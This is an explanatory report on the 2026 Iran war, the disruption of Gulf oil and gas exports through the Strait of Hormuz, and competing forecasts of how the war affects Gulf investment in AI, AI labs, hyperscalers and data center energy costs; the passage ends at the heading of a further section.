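# The Iran war's effect on Gulf investment in AI and on data center energy costs

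## The war, the Strait of Hormuz and the Gulf's place in the AI industry

The 2026 Iran war, between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran and its regional allies on the other, began on 28 February 2026 and was still going on in early December. The fighting soon reached Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain, Arab states on the Persian Gulf that sell a large part of the world's oil and gas. In the years before the war, these states had also become big investors in artificial intelligence (AI) and had begun to host AI data centers. From March onward, commentators disagreed about how a long war would affect the AI boom. Some expected it to end the boom, some expected little effect, and others thought it would hurt data center owners more than the companies that develop AI models.

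### The course of the war

The war began with joint US and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases across the Middle East the same day, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), a chronology from the Chinese state news agency. The US government gave several reasons for going to war, including to keep Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Critics called the attack a war of aggression and a breach of international law. Several Gulf states attacked Iran after it struck their territory.

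The Strait of Hormuz, a channel between Iran and Oman that narrows to 34 kilometers, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through it, along with about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is chilled so that ships can carry it. According to a Xinhua chronology, Iranian media reported on 2 March that Iran had closed the Strait. A day later, a deputy commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said Iran had full control of it. Iran threatened and attacked merchant ships and laid mines, and most shipowners then stayed away.

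Rising insurance rates gave shipowners another reason to avoid the strait. Cover against war damage had cost 0.125% of a ship's insured value per passage, or $125,000 for a ship insured for $100 million. The rate rose to between 0.2% and 0.4% in the days before the first strikes, then to four to six times that level in the week to 9 March. By 3 March, energy exports from the region had halted and producers from Qatar to Iraq had stopped output, Reuters reported (Saba and Elimam, 2026, *Global Energy Costs Soar as Iran Crisis Disrupts Shipping*).

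On 18 March, after US and Israeli attacks on its South Pars gas field, Iran carried out a threat to hit energy plants in neighboring countries. One target was Ras Laffan, the industrial complex where Qatar liquefies its gas. Argus Media reported two attacks there, late that day and early on 19 March. The state company QatarEnergy said they had done "extensive damage" to Pearl, a plant that turns gas into liquid fuels, and to several LNG facilities. Iranian drones also hit two refineries in Kuwait and one in Saudi Arabia. Repairing a wrecked gas plant takes far longer than bringing tankers back after a truce, so part of the damage was bound to outlast any reopening of the Strait.

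Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire between the United States and Iran, which began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad a few days later produced no agreement. On 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports to press Iran to give up its grip on the Strait, according to ABC News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026). Iran was meanwhile obstructing the Gulf's trade. President Donald Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April. In early May he launched a naval operation to guide merchant ships out of the Gulf, but suspended it within days.

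On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding (Xinhua dates it 18 June), which opened a 60-day period for negotiating a final peace. It called on Iran to dilute its stock of highly enriched uranium, and it waived US-backed sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely. The truce held, with interruptions, for three weeks. On 8 July the United States struck 80 targets in Iran and Iran attacked 85 US military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, by Xinhua's count, and Trump said the ceasefire "is over". Xinhua's chronology of the episode begins with the US strikes, but ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes them as retaliation for Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the Strait. The 60 days ended on 17 August without a final agreement, and two days later Trump announced a campaign of economic pressure on any country that gave Iran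 a lifeline.

By then Saudi Arabia was sending much of its oil west through its East-West Pipeline, which avoids the Strait by running 1,200 kilometers from the Gulf coast to Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea. This route was also vulnerable because the Red Sea's southern exit passes Yemen, where the Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, control much of the coast. The first Houthi-linked attacks on Red Sea shipping in a year targeted two Saudi tankers on 23 July, according to S&P Global's *Oil tops $100/b after Houthis attack two Saudi tankers in Red Sea* (2026). On 8 September the Houthis attacked four cities in southern Saudi Arabia, wounding more than 70 people and setting oil installations on fire, according to DiSavino's *Oil prices hit six-week high after Houthis attack Saudi sites*.

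Two days later, drones hit the pipeline itself, and the Saudi energy ministry shut it down. Saudi Arabia blamed Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. *Saudi pipeline hit by drones will be out of service for weeks* (Magdy, 2026) cites regional officials who said repairs could take three to five weeks. The pipeline had been carrying between 2.6 and 4 million barrels a day since late August. During the same days, the Houthis seized more islands along the Red Sea shipping routes, and in October they launched a wave of drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

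The Strait remained at least partly open in early December, but there was no new ceasefire. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that two tankers had caught fire after striking mines there on the night of 1 December, and that three others had struck mines shortly before, according to *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026). At about the same time, Trump said that the US government no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran, according to *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (EconoTimes, 2026).

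### How much oil gets out

When tankers cannot load, onshore storage tanks fill up and producers have to close wells. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that six Gulf producers had together cut production by 10.5 million barrels a day in April. The loss peaked at 10.9 million in May, according to the November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Shipments through the Strait averaged 4.9 million barrels a day in the second quarter, according to an EIA estimate in S&P Global's *US EIA raises Brent outlook to $87/b on Hormuz shipping constraints* (2026). That is about a quarter of the prewar flow.

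Over the summer, traffic through the Strait fell when fighting intensified and recovered when it eased. In the last week of August, just before a new round of fighting began on the 30th, 8 to 9 million barrels a day moved through the Strait, twice as much as the week before. By 9 September the flow had dropped below 2 million barrels a day, according to figures from the research firm Rystad Energy in The Jerusalem Post.

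In the autumn, exports recovered despite continued attacks, because shippers had worked out a routine. Tankers cross the Strait at night with their location transmitters and the crew's mobile phones switched off, using a lane near the coast of Oman that US forces protect. In the Gulf of Oman, they pump their oil into other tankers, which wait at a safe distance and carry it to Asia. About two-thirds of the region's exports now take this route, according to Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026), and pipelines that bypass the Strait carry the rest.

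Rystad estimates in the same article that Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of crude a day in November, or some 80% of the 15 to 16 million they exported before the war. Exports had recovered almost completely in October and then slipped, partly because Iran stepped up its attacks and partly because less oil came through the Saudi pipeline. Preliminary tanker tracking that Pan reported puts the share just above 80%. But analysts told the Associated Press that the workarounds cost too much to last and that a sudden escalation could cut them off. Between the start of the war and early December, 26 seafarers died at work.

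### The price of oil

Brent is the main international benchmark price of crude oil. The spot price is for a cargo available now, while the futures price, the one in most headlines, is for delivery in a later month. The table gives monthly average spot prices beside the EIA's estimates of lost output. The figures for February to April come from EIA's *Crude Oil Prices* (2026), and most of the later ones from the agency's monthly outlooks. Those for July and August are from Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA sees Brent near $90/bbl in second-half 2026 amid Middle East disruptions* (2026). The prices for May, July and September are calculated from the month-to-month changes that the EIA reported.

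| 2026 | Brent, average spot price per barrel | Middle East crude output shut in, million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| February | $71 | – |
| March | $103 | – |
| April | $117 | 10.5 |
| May | $107 | 10.9 |
| June | $85 | – |
| July | $84 | 5.0 |
| August | $91 | 6.7 |
| September | $114 | – |
| October | $124 | 2.5 |

Brent futures closed at $118.35 on 31 March, the year's highest close through the end of October, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 13.63% This Month* (2026). That price was for the May contract on its last day, when few people were still trading it, and the June contract closed at $103.97 the same day. April's spot average shows that buyers of actual cargoes were still paying close to $118.

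The June memorandum brought the oil price almost back to its prewar level. Futures ended June at about $73, and the spot price touched $69 on 2 July, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions*. Prices then rose again, more slowly than in the spring. Futures passed $100 on 23 July amid the attacks on the Saudi tankers, fell back in August, and reached $109 in mid-September after the pipeline shutdown and $117.64 on 30 October. The average price of diesel in the United States had passed $6 a gallon, a record, by 11 September, according to ABC13 Houston's *Saudi Arabia shuts down major oil pipeline* (2026).

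October's average spot price was the highest since July 2022. It was also above every daily futures close that month, which suggests that buyers were paying extra for immediate delivery. Prices were this high even though exports had nearly recovered. The EIA points to global oil stocks, which had been shrinking for months, and to attacks on tankers in the Middle East and the Black Sea, which had made ships scarce and freight expensive. The extra supply lowered prices only after a delay, and spot Brent fell below $100 on 4 November.

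Futures traded above $96 on 2 December and closed at $95.33, a figure calculated from the price moves in AsiaOne's *Oil rises for a third day* (2026). By the next afternoon they were at $93.18, roughly 30% above the prewar price, according to Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026). Weak demand has helped limit the price. The EIA expects the world to use 2 million barrels a day less in 2026 than in 2025, with much of the drop in China. It forecasts Brent below $90 in the second quarter of 2027 and at $77 by the end of that year, provided that the Gulf's exports keep recovering.

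### What the Gulf has to do with AI

The companies that matter most here are AI labs, which mainly develop and sell AI models, and hyperscalers, which own very large fleets of data centers. The labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They use it for training, which produces a new model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer users' requests. Both require chips, buildings and electricity, and most of this has to be paid for years before the income arrives.

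Some of that money comes from the Gulf, where governments put part of their oil and gas income into state-owned investment funds, called sovereign wealth funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and the Qatar Investment Authority are among the largest. Gulf funds have bought shares in AI labs and promised money for data centers at home and abroad. Many of these promises are pledges, or announced plans to invest over several years, and a government short of cash can spread a pledge over more years without canceling it.

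The war need not leave such a government short of money, because higher oil prices can make up for lower export volumes. Before the war, Gulf producers exported about 15.5 million barrels of crude a day at about $71 a barrel, earning $1.1 billion a day. In November they exported 13 million barrels a day, which would earn $1.2 billion at the month-end Brent price of about $90. In May, however, a price of $107 could not make up for nearly 11 million barrels a day of lost output. The effect also varies widely between countries. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines that avoid the Strait, but Qatar can export its LNG only by ship through Hormuz, and Ras Laffan was also damaged. Higher freight and insurance costs further reduce what all of them earn.

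The Gulf is also a location for AI data centers. Its governments offer hyperscalers and AI labs cheap energy, land and state backing, and facilities there can serve users in the Middle East, South Asia and East Africa with little delay. Since 28 February, those facilities have been within range of Iranian missiles and drones.

The AI industry also depends on the Gulf for fuel and materials. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, and both economies import nearly all their fuel. Asia took an estimated 84% of the crude that went through the Strait in 2024. Qatar's gas plants also produce helium, which chipmakers need. The effect on data centers' electricity costs is less direct because they burn very little oil. Most draw on power grids where natural gas often sets the price, and gas prices, unlike oil prices, vary widely by region. Oil at $100 a barrel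 therefore does not by itself make a data center in Texas more expensive to run, but it raises the owner's costs more slowly through general inflation and the interest rate on construction loans.

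## The forecast that the war would split the AI boom in two

About four weeks into the war, the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson forecast that it would split the AI boom but probably not end it. She expected hyperscalers to take most of the damage and AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be better protected. Her column first appeared in late March 2026, and The Star reprinted it as *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two*. Olson based the forecast on a distinction she thought investors had long overlooked.

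### The argument

Olson divides AI, which investors had treated as one business, into two. One builds and runs data centers, at enormous expense, and the other sells access to AI models and is cheaper to run. Olson does not explain why this difference should matter in a war. One plausible reason is that a company that has borrowed and built cannot undo its investment when costs rise, while a company that rents its computers can change its plans more easily.

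The war threatened the infrastructure business's funding, energy and chip supply. Gulf states had pledged an estimated $2 trillion to AI, money that Olson now considered precarious. The hyperscalers' $1.15 trillion buildout relied on cheap, reliable energy, and natural gas supplied about 40% of the electricity US data centers used. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co (TSMC) makes nearly all of Nvidia's high-end chips, and Taiwan got about a third of its fuel from the Middle East and most of its helium from Qatar. Chipmakers use helium to cool and protect silicon wafers. After the attack on Ras Laffan the week before, Olson thought chip output might take months to recover fully.

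The labs looked safer because consumers, businesses and governments were already paying them for subscriptions and access. Olson expected businesses to keep their contracts in uncertain times, hoping AI would make them efficient enough to get through a weak economy. Rising energy prices would also directly raise costs for the owner of a data center, but not for the lab that rents it.

Olson's last point in the labs' favor is that inference has a much lower energy load than training, and one that is more distributed and easier to manage. Inference also adds up, especially for OpenAI with its 900 million weekly users, but training a leading model keeps thousands of chips running continuously for weeks or months. A lab under pressure could therefore delay its next model and focus on getting businesses to use its existing ones, which would keep its income and postpone a large expense. A hyperscaler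 with a half-finished data center cannot do the same, because the building earns nothing until it is complete.

Olson ranks Nvidia as perhaps the most exposed company. It earns most of its revenue by selling chips to hyperscalers, so a slower buildout would shrink its orders just as trouble in Taiwan made its chips harder to produce. Nvidia also has no recurring income comparable to the monthly cloud payments that Alphabet and Amazon can fall back on. Olson also sees new doubt over the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which the US government approved in November 2025. Nvidia declined to comment, according to the copy of the column in Advisor Perspectives.

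The Gulf deal is the weakest part of the case about Nvidia. Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work* (2026), a list of publications from the research group Epoch AI. Even at $50,000 apiece, the deal's 70,000 chips would bring in $3.5 billion, about half a percent of the nearly $700 billion that hyperscalers were expected to spend on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Nvidia's revenue depends far more on whether the hyperscalers keep building.

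### The March figures

Olson put annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $19 billion for Anthropic and about $25 billion for OpenAI. Both figures were sound at the time but soon out of date. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March, and also puts OpenAI's at about $25 billion. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Anthropic had passed $30 billion by early April, and the two labs together had reached $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

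The gas figure comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). According to its *Energy supply for AI*, gas supplies over 40% of the electricity used by data centers in the United States, renewables 24%, nuclear around 20% and coal around 15%. Worldwide, gas supplies 26%. These percentages include grid electricity, which the agency divides up by the fuels that local power plants use, so they do not mean that American data centers buy 40% of their energy as gas at the market price.

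Olson gives neither a period nor a source for the $1.15 trillion. It matches a forecast of US hyperscalers' spending over the three years to 2027 that circulated in 2025 and appears in TechRadar's *US hyperscalers set to spend nearly $1.2 trillion in just three years*. If that is the source, the figure was too low. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, which together already exceed $1.15 trillion, and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. A larger buildout helps Olson's case because it leaves the owners with more at stake. The $2 trillion is the least precise of the figures. Olson attributes it to "some estimates", and it includes pledges rather than payments.

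### Premises and predictions

Written out in full, the split forecast has six premises:

1. Gulf money helps pay for the AI buildout, and the war makes that money less certain.
2. The war makes fuel more expensive, natural gas in particular, and this raises the cost of running data centers.
3. The owners of data centers bear most of the extra cost, and the labs that rent from them bear little.
4. The war disrupts chip production by cutting Taiwan's fuel and Qatar's helium.
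5. The labs' customers keep paying despite the war.
6. The labs can postpone training and live on inference.

If all of these hold, companies that own infrastructure or supply it should lose more than AI labs do, and their position should worsen the longer the war lasts. Olson does not list any tests, but the argument implies several things that one could observe:

- Gulf investors cancel, reduce or delay their pledges.
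- Hyperscalers pay more for electricity and cannot recover the difference from their tenants.
- Chip deliveries slip for months, hyperscalers build more slowly and Nvidia's orders fall.
- AI labs keep their customers and continue to grow, even if they release new models less often.
- Hyperscalers and Nvidia do worse than the labs, by a margin that widens with time.

The last of these is easy to misjudge because the labs were already growing much faster than the hyperscalers before the war. Anthropic reported in February that its annualized revenue was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. According to Epoch AI, the operating cash flow of the five largest hyperscalers (the cash their business brings in before investment) was growing by about 23% a year. The labs would probably have outgrown the hyperscalers in 2026 without the war. Evidence for a split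 therefore has to show that the war set the hyperscalers back, for instance by making them cut their building plans. The forecast would also fail if both groups prospered or both collapsed.

### Tenants and landlords

Some of the forecast's premises fit poorly with how the industry works. The labs rent computing power from the companies that Olson expects to suffer, and OpenAI alone rents from five cloud providers. Olson allows for this by writing that the labs are "not directly exposed" to energy costs, but a provider whose costs rise will try to charge the labs more. Whether it succeeds depends on the contract and on how badly the lab needs the capacity. Axios reported in April that even record capital expenditure was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, so the providers were in a strong position to raise prices. A fixed-price contract would protect a lab only for the capacity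 it already had, and both labs constantly needed more.

Rent is also the largest cost of running a model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on computing power for inference while GPT-5 was its flagship model, from August to December 2025. At those figures, a 10% rise in rents would cut the $2 billion gross profit by $400 million.

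The labs' business is also expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. That is twice its annualized revenue in March. Anthropic has begun to invest in infrastructure itself. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* links nearly $50 billion of debt to that project. A lab with such plans depends on lenders and construction schedules much as a hyperscaler does.

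### Who needs the Gulf's money

Olson's premise about Gulf money may apply to the wrong companies, because Gulf funds were buying shares in the labs that Olson describes as insulated. In February MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic with other firms. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA, 2026) announced that it had increased its stake in the same round. In the week of Olson's column, MGX was preparing to co-lead a further investment of about $10 billion in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). That money completed a $122 billion round, which closed on 31 March.

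It is less clear how much the labs depended on Gulf investors, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed how much MGX paid. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank anchored OpenAI's round, while the Singaporean fund GIC and the American investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's. With so many other buyers, either lab might have replaced a Gulf investor that dropped out, perhaps at a lower price per share.

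Hyperscalers, by contrast, paid for most of their building with their own income, so a Gulf fund's withdrawal from AI would not have stopped Microsoft from building. Epoch AI found that the combined operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle still exceeded their capital expenditure up to the first quarter of 2026. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) identified supply bottlenecks and investors' appetite as more likely than cash flow to limit their spending.

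But this independence was shrinking. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year, three times as fast as cash flow, and on those trends it would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In Epoch AI's extrapolation, Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). They also set up joint ventures in which outside investors supply the equity, private lenders supply the debt and the hyperscaler leases the finished data center. Gulf funds can invest through these deals, which also make the cost of building more sensitive to interest rates. Most of the bonds, however, run for more than five years, so a wartime rise in rates would affect new borrowing far more than existing debt.

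### How long a lab can wait

A lab could in principle support itself by selling inference, since GPT-5 brought in more than it cost to run. But when Sevilla and colleagues also subtract salaries, marketing and administration, they find that OpenAI roughly broke even before any spending on research. The income was also short-lived, because GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only four months and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. A lab that stops developing new models can expect to lose customers to one that continues. This would matter less if the war forced every lab to slow down equally, but Google can pay for training with profits from its other businesses.

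To save a large sum, a lab would have to stop most of its research as well as delay its next big model. The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found shares of 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Such cuts look costly, because OpenAI attributes revenue growth to better products, and better products to more capable models.

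A lab may also have to pay for computing power that it no longer wants. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculated in October that Anthropic had commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power when it filed its S-1, the document that a US company publishes before an IPO. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, which would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. This weakens the claim about sticky contracts, but not Olson's underlying reason for it, since companies that have built AI into their daily work may stay because they find it useful, even if their contracts let them leave. Business contracts also brought in just over 40% of revenue in March at OpenAI, the market leader, with most of the rest coming from consumers.

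Financial trouble at an AI lab would quickly affect the companies that rent it computing capacity. By July, creditors were concerned about hyperscalers' reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). On 9 July the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, citing soaring capital expenditure, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Oracle fits Olson's description of an overextended infrastructure company better than any other hyperscaler, but part of its risk comes from the labs, which the forecast treats as the safer half of the boom.

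## The view that the war could bring down the whole AI boom

Some commentators expected the AI labs to suffer along with everyone else. They thought the war could set off failures in energy, chips and finance that would bring down the whole AI boom. The fullest case for this fragility view is Wong and Warzel's *Welcome to a Multidimensional Economic Disaster* (2026), which The Atlantic published in late March, within days of Olson's column. It relies heavily on Paul Kedrosky, whom the economist Krugman (2025) introduces in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* as an investor and MIT research fellow.

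### Many weak points at once

Kedrosky compared the AI industry with commercial real estate in the 2008 financial crisis and found AI unusual in having "all of these interlocking points of fragility". Energy, manufacturing, finance and geopolitics were fragile at the same time. Chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan depended on fuel and materials from the Gulf, and Gulf governments invested in the American companies that bought the chips. Hyperscalers issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their average in earlier years, and private investment firms borrowed more to build data centers for them. Wong and Warzel also thought China might invade Taiwan while the war occupied American forces.

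Trouble at one of these points can spread to the others. If chips run short, new data centers stand empty and earn no rent, so their owners struggle to repay lenders, and some of the money at risk belongs to pension funds and insurers. *Why the Iran War May Have Just Killed the AI Boom*, an article from March, applied similar reasoning to $1.5 trillion of planned spending, which its summary (2026) describes as assuming a working global supply chain. David Pan of the rating agency Moody's made the same point about $650 billion of American spending in Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*.

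Kedrosky concluded from the number of weak points that a crash was certain: "There are too many ways for it to fail for it not to fail." More weak points do make a failure more likely, but not certain. If five independent dangers each have a one in ten chance of striking in a given year, the chance that at least one strikes is 41%. With ten such dangers, it is 65%. Even then, a single failure would end the boom only if it were serious enough and companies found no way around it.

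The dangers are also linked, as Kedrosky's word "interlocking" implies. Several have the same cause, the closing of the Strait, so they tend to occur together. If the odds of each danger stay the same, this makes it more likely that several occur in the same year, but also more likely that none do.

Wong and Warzel have stronger support for their claims about how much damage a crash would do. They write that practically all US economic growth in the last months of 2025 came from AI investment. World trade had become similarly dependent on it. *AI investment and Middle East conflict shape outlook for global trade* (Staiger, 2026) reports that goods such as processors and chipmaking equipment made up a sixth of merchandise trade in 2025 but almost half of its growth.

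### From the oil price to the next funding round

In the financial part of the argument, expensive oil raises prices across the economy, and central banks keep interest rates higher to contain the inflation. Companies then pay more to borrow, and some planned data centers are no longer worth building. As companies cancel them, investors sell shares in the businesses that expected to own or supply them. Lower share prices and warier lenders make it harder for AI companies to pay for the next round of construction.

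The first steps in this chain would hurt any indebted industry. The Information's *What the Iran War Means for the Funding of AI* (2026) described them in mid-March, when investors had to give up hope of further interest rate cuts. By 27 March the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, had risen by 0.47 percentage points since the start of the war. The two-year yield had risen by 0.61 points, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Investors still expected a short war, so a long one could have pushed yields higher.

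An increase of this size is small for hyperscalers. An extra half percentage point on $121 billion of new debt costs about $600 million a year, less than a thousandth of the nearly $700 billion they planned to spend on AI in 2026. Investors were still willing to lend. Amazon sold roughly $50 billion of bonds in the second week of the war and had orders for more, even though drones had just damaged three of its data centers.

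Higher rates matter much more to a heavily indebted project. Suppose the owners of a $10 billion data center borrow $8 billion and expect to earn $200 million a year after interest. If their interest rate rises by half a percentage point, they pay another $40 million a year, a fifth of their expected profit. The newsletter Arpu argues that lenders priced their loans to the hyperscalers' joint ventures like safe infrastructure debt and overlooked how exposed the data centers were to the price of natural gas. But a fixed-rate loan, like the hyperscalers' own bonds, costs more only once the borrower has to refinance.

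Energy costs also strain the same projects. Electricity makes up roughly half of a data center's operating expenses, according to a Financial Times article reprinted in Female Invest's *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*. Other industries that use a lot of power, such as aluminum smelting, face the same problem. Data centers face a political risk more specific to AI, because many American consumers already blamed them for their electricity bills. The Information expected higher fuel prices to strengthen local opposition to new data centers.

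Private investment firms also play a role specific to AI. During the pandemic they bought software companies, which have since lost value because investors expect AI to replace their products. The firms then put money into data centers, assuming that rent from technology companies would cover the debt. Wong and Warzel see the firms as at risk on both investments. The two risks should partly offset each other, though, since software companies ought to recover if AI disappoints.

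Before the war, investors had already begun to withdraw money from private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system. The Bank of England's committee reported that some funds had limited withdrawals, and it expected higher interest rates to put more pressure on the funds. It also noted that private markets had grown from about $3 trillion in 2008 to $18 trillion in 2025 and had not been tested by a severe downturn at their current size.

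Share prices had also started to fall before the war. By late March, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle had lost between 8% and 27% of their value since the start of the year. The Bank of England attributed the earlier selling to worries about the hyperscalers' growing debts and uncertain returns. It thought the war could increase these worries, not that it had caused the decline.

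Once share prices fall, the AI industry's finances can make the damage worse. James Smith of the bank ING describes a handful of companies that raise money, buy chips, rent computing power and book revenue "off one another" (Fortune, 2026). He says this need not end in disaster. Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia also own shares in AI labs and count increases in the value of those shares as income. If a lab had to sell new shares at a lower price, its backers would report losses, and their own shares might fall.

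A recession could set off the same sequence without any trouble in the bond market. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, expects AI capital expenditure to "evaporate" in a recession, according to Futurism's *Curtain Call*. But an economist told Fortune (2026) in March that a weak economy could also hurt AI companies' earnings while demand for AI held up. In that case, share prices could fall a long way while data centers stayed in use.

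### How far the warnings went

Official institutions gave milder warnings than the commentators did. Robert Staiger, chief economist of the World Trade Organization (WTO), told the Guardian in March that if energy prices stayed high all year, they "could put a crimp on the AI boom". He was concerned because a few very large companies made most of the investment and the technology was still unproven. Gizmodo turned this into a much stronger claim in its headline, *Higher Oil Prices From Trump’s Iran War Risk Killing the AI Boom* (2026).

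The WTO's own forecasts for 2026 do not include a crash. The WTO expected merchandise trade to grow 1.9%, with half a percentage point less if oil prices stayed high all year and half a point more if AI spending kept up its pace. Staiger writes that the gain from AI spending could offset much of the loss from oil prices, so the WTO thought it possible for expensive oil and an AI boom to last through the same year. The condition in Staiger's warning has largely been met, since Brent's monthly average price stayed above its February level from March through October.

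In April, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas (2026), concluded in *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* that the war had halted the momentum the world economy had at the start of the year. That momentum had come partly from the technology boom and from favorable financial conditions, which the boom itself depends on.

The most pessimistic writers treated the war as one of several causes. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who chairs the Digital Planet research program at Tufts University, called an "AI doomsday" highly probable in an essay for Foreign Policy on 25 March. Chakravorti (2026) based the argument on a series of events in February, although the war began only on the last day of that month. Chakravorti's doomsday covers more than a financial crash; the possible disasters include an "epistemic crisis" and "wars, hot and cold",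 according to The Week's *Could the Iran war pop the AI bubble?* An article on the left-wing site ZNetwork called the word "bubble" too weak and predicted a "systemic collapse".

### Why the labs would fall too

Olson expected paying customers to protect the labs, but Kedrosky doubted that the labs had a sound product to sell. The labs charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes, and the cost of a token has been falling fast. Kedrosky called this "a death spiral to zero", according to Wong and Warzel, who compare tokens to commodities such as crude oil and steel. If one lab's tokens are as good as another's, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of producing them, leaving little to pay for research.

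A falling price reduces revenue only if usage grows too slowly to make up for it. If the price halves and customers use three times as many tokens, revenue rises by half. This is closer to what happened in 2026, when the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than doubled between March and August. Such growth does not prove that the labs are profitable, but it is hard to reconcile with a spiral to zero.

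The stronger reason to expect the labs to fall is that they depend on the same sources of money as the hyperscalers. If lenders stopped financing data centers, a lab would run short of computing power even if its customers stayed. Under the split forecast, a lab can wait out the war by delaying its next model, but under the fragility view it may be unable to, because its investors and suppliers would be in trouble at the same time.

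### What would prove it right or wrong

Wong and Warzel do not say when the crash would come or what would have to cause it. They write that another shock could well start a financial crisis even if Iran and the Strait do not. Kedrosky was sure only that the system "must break, so it will". If AI shares collapsed in 2028 after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Kedrosky would have been right about AI, but the collapse would not be evidence about the effects of the Iran war. Wong and Warzel also thought that even a slowdown could be devastating for many investors.

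The economist Andy Xie argued in the South China Morning Post that the war had already locked in high inflation and weak growth by cutting supplies of oil and fertilizer. According to his column's headline, which appears in PulseAugur's *Geopolitical conflict threatens to burst AI stock bubble*, even a quick peace could no longer rescue AI shares.

A forecast by the research firm Capital Economics is much easier to check. In June it predicted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would end 2026 at 8,250 and then fall by 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027, according to Fortune (2026). But it expected the fall because investors' hopes for earnings were becoming unrealistic, so even an accurate forecast would not show that the war caused the fall.

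The causal chain can be tested sooner than the prediction of a crash. If the war is undermining the boom through finance, lenders can be expected to refuse AI borrowers or charge them much more than before, companies to cancel data centers because financing or energy has become too expensive, and the labs to struggle to raise funds. Fundraising trouble at the labs would also count against the split forecast.

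Rising share prices are weaker evidence against the fragility view, because a bubble can keep growing before it bursts. Wells Fargo analysts told clients on 12 May that the closed Strait was inflating the AI bubble and would keep inflating it until some "breaking point", according to *Wells Fargo says the war in Iran is inflating the AI bubble* (2026). They did not think that point was near, and they advised clients to own AI shares. In late August, MacroBusiness' *Iran is coming for the AI bubble* (2026) still expected the war to eventually hurt the market. At the time, fund managers held more American shares than usual and almost record-low amounts of cash.

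## The view that the war would do little to slow AI

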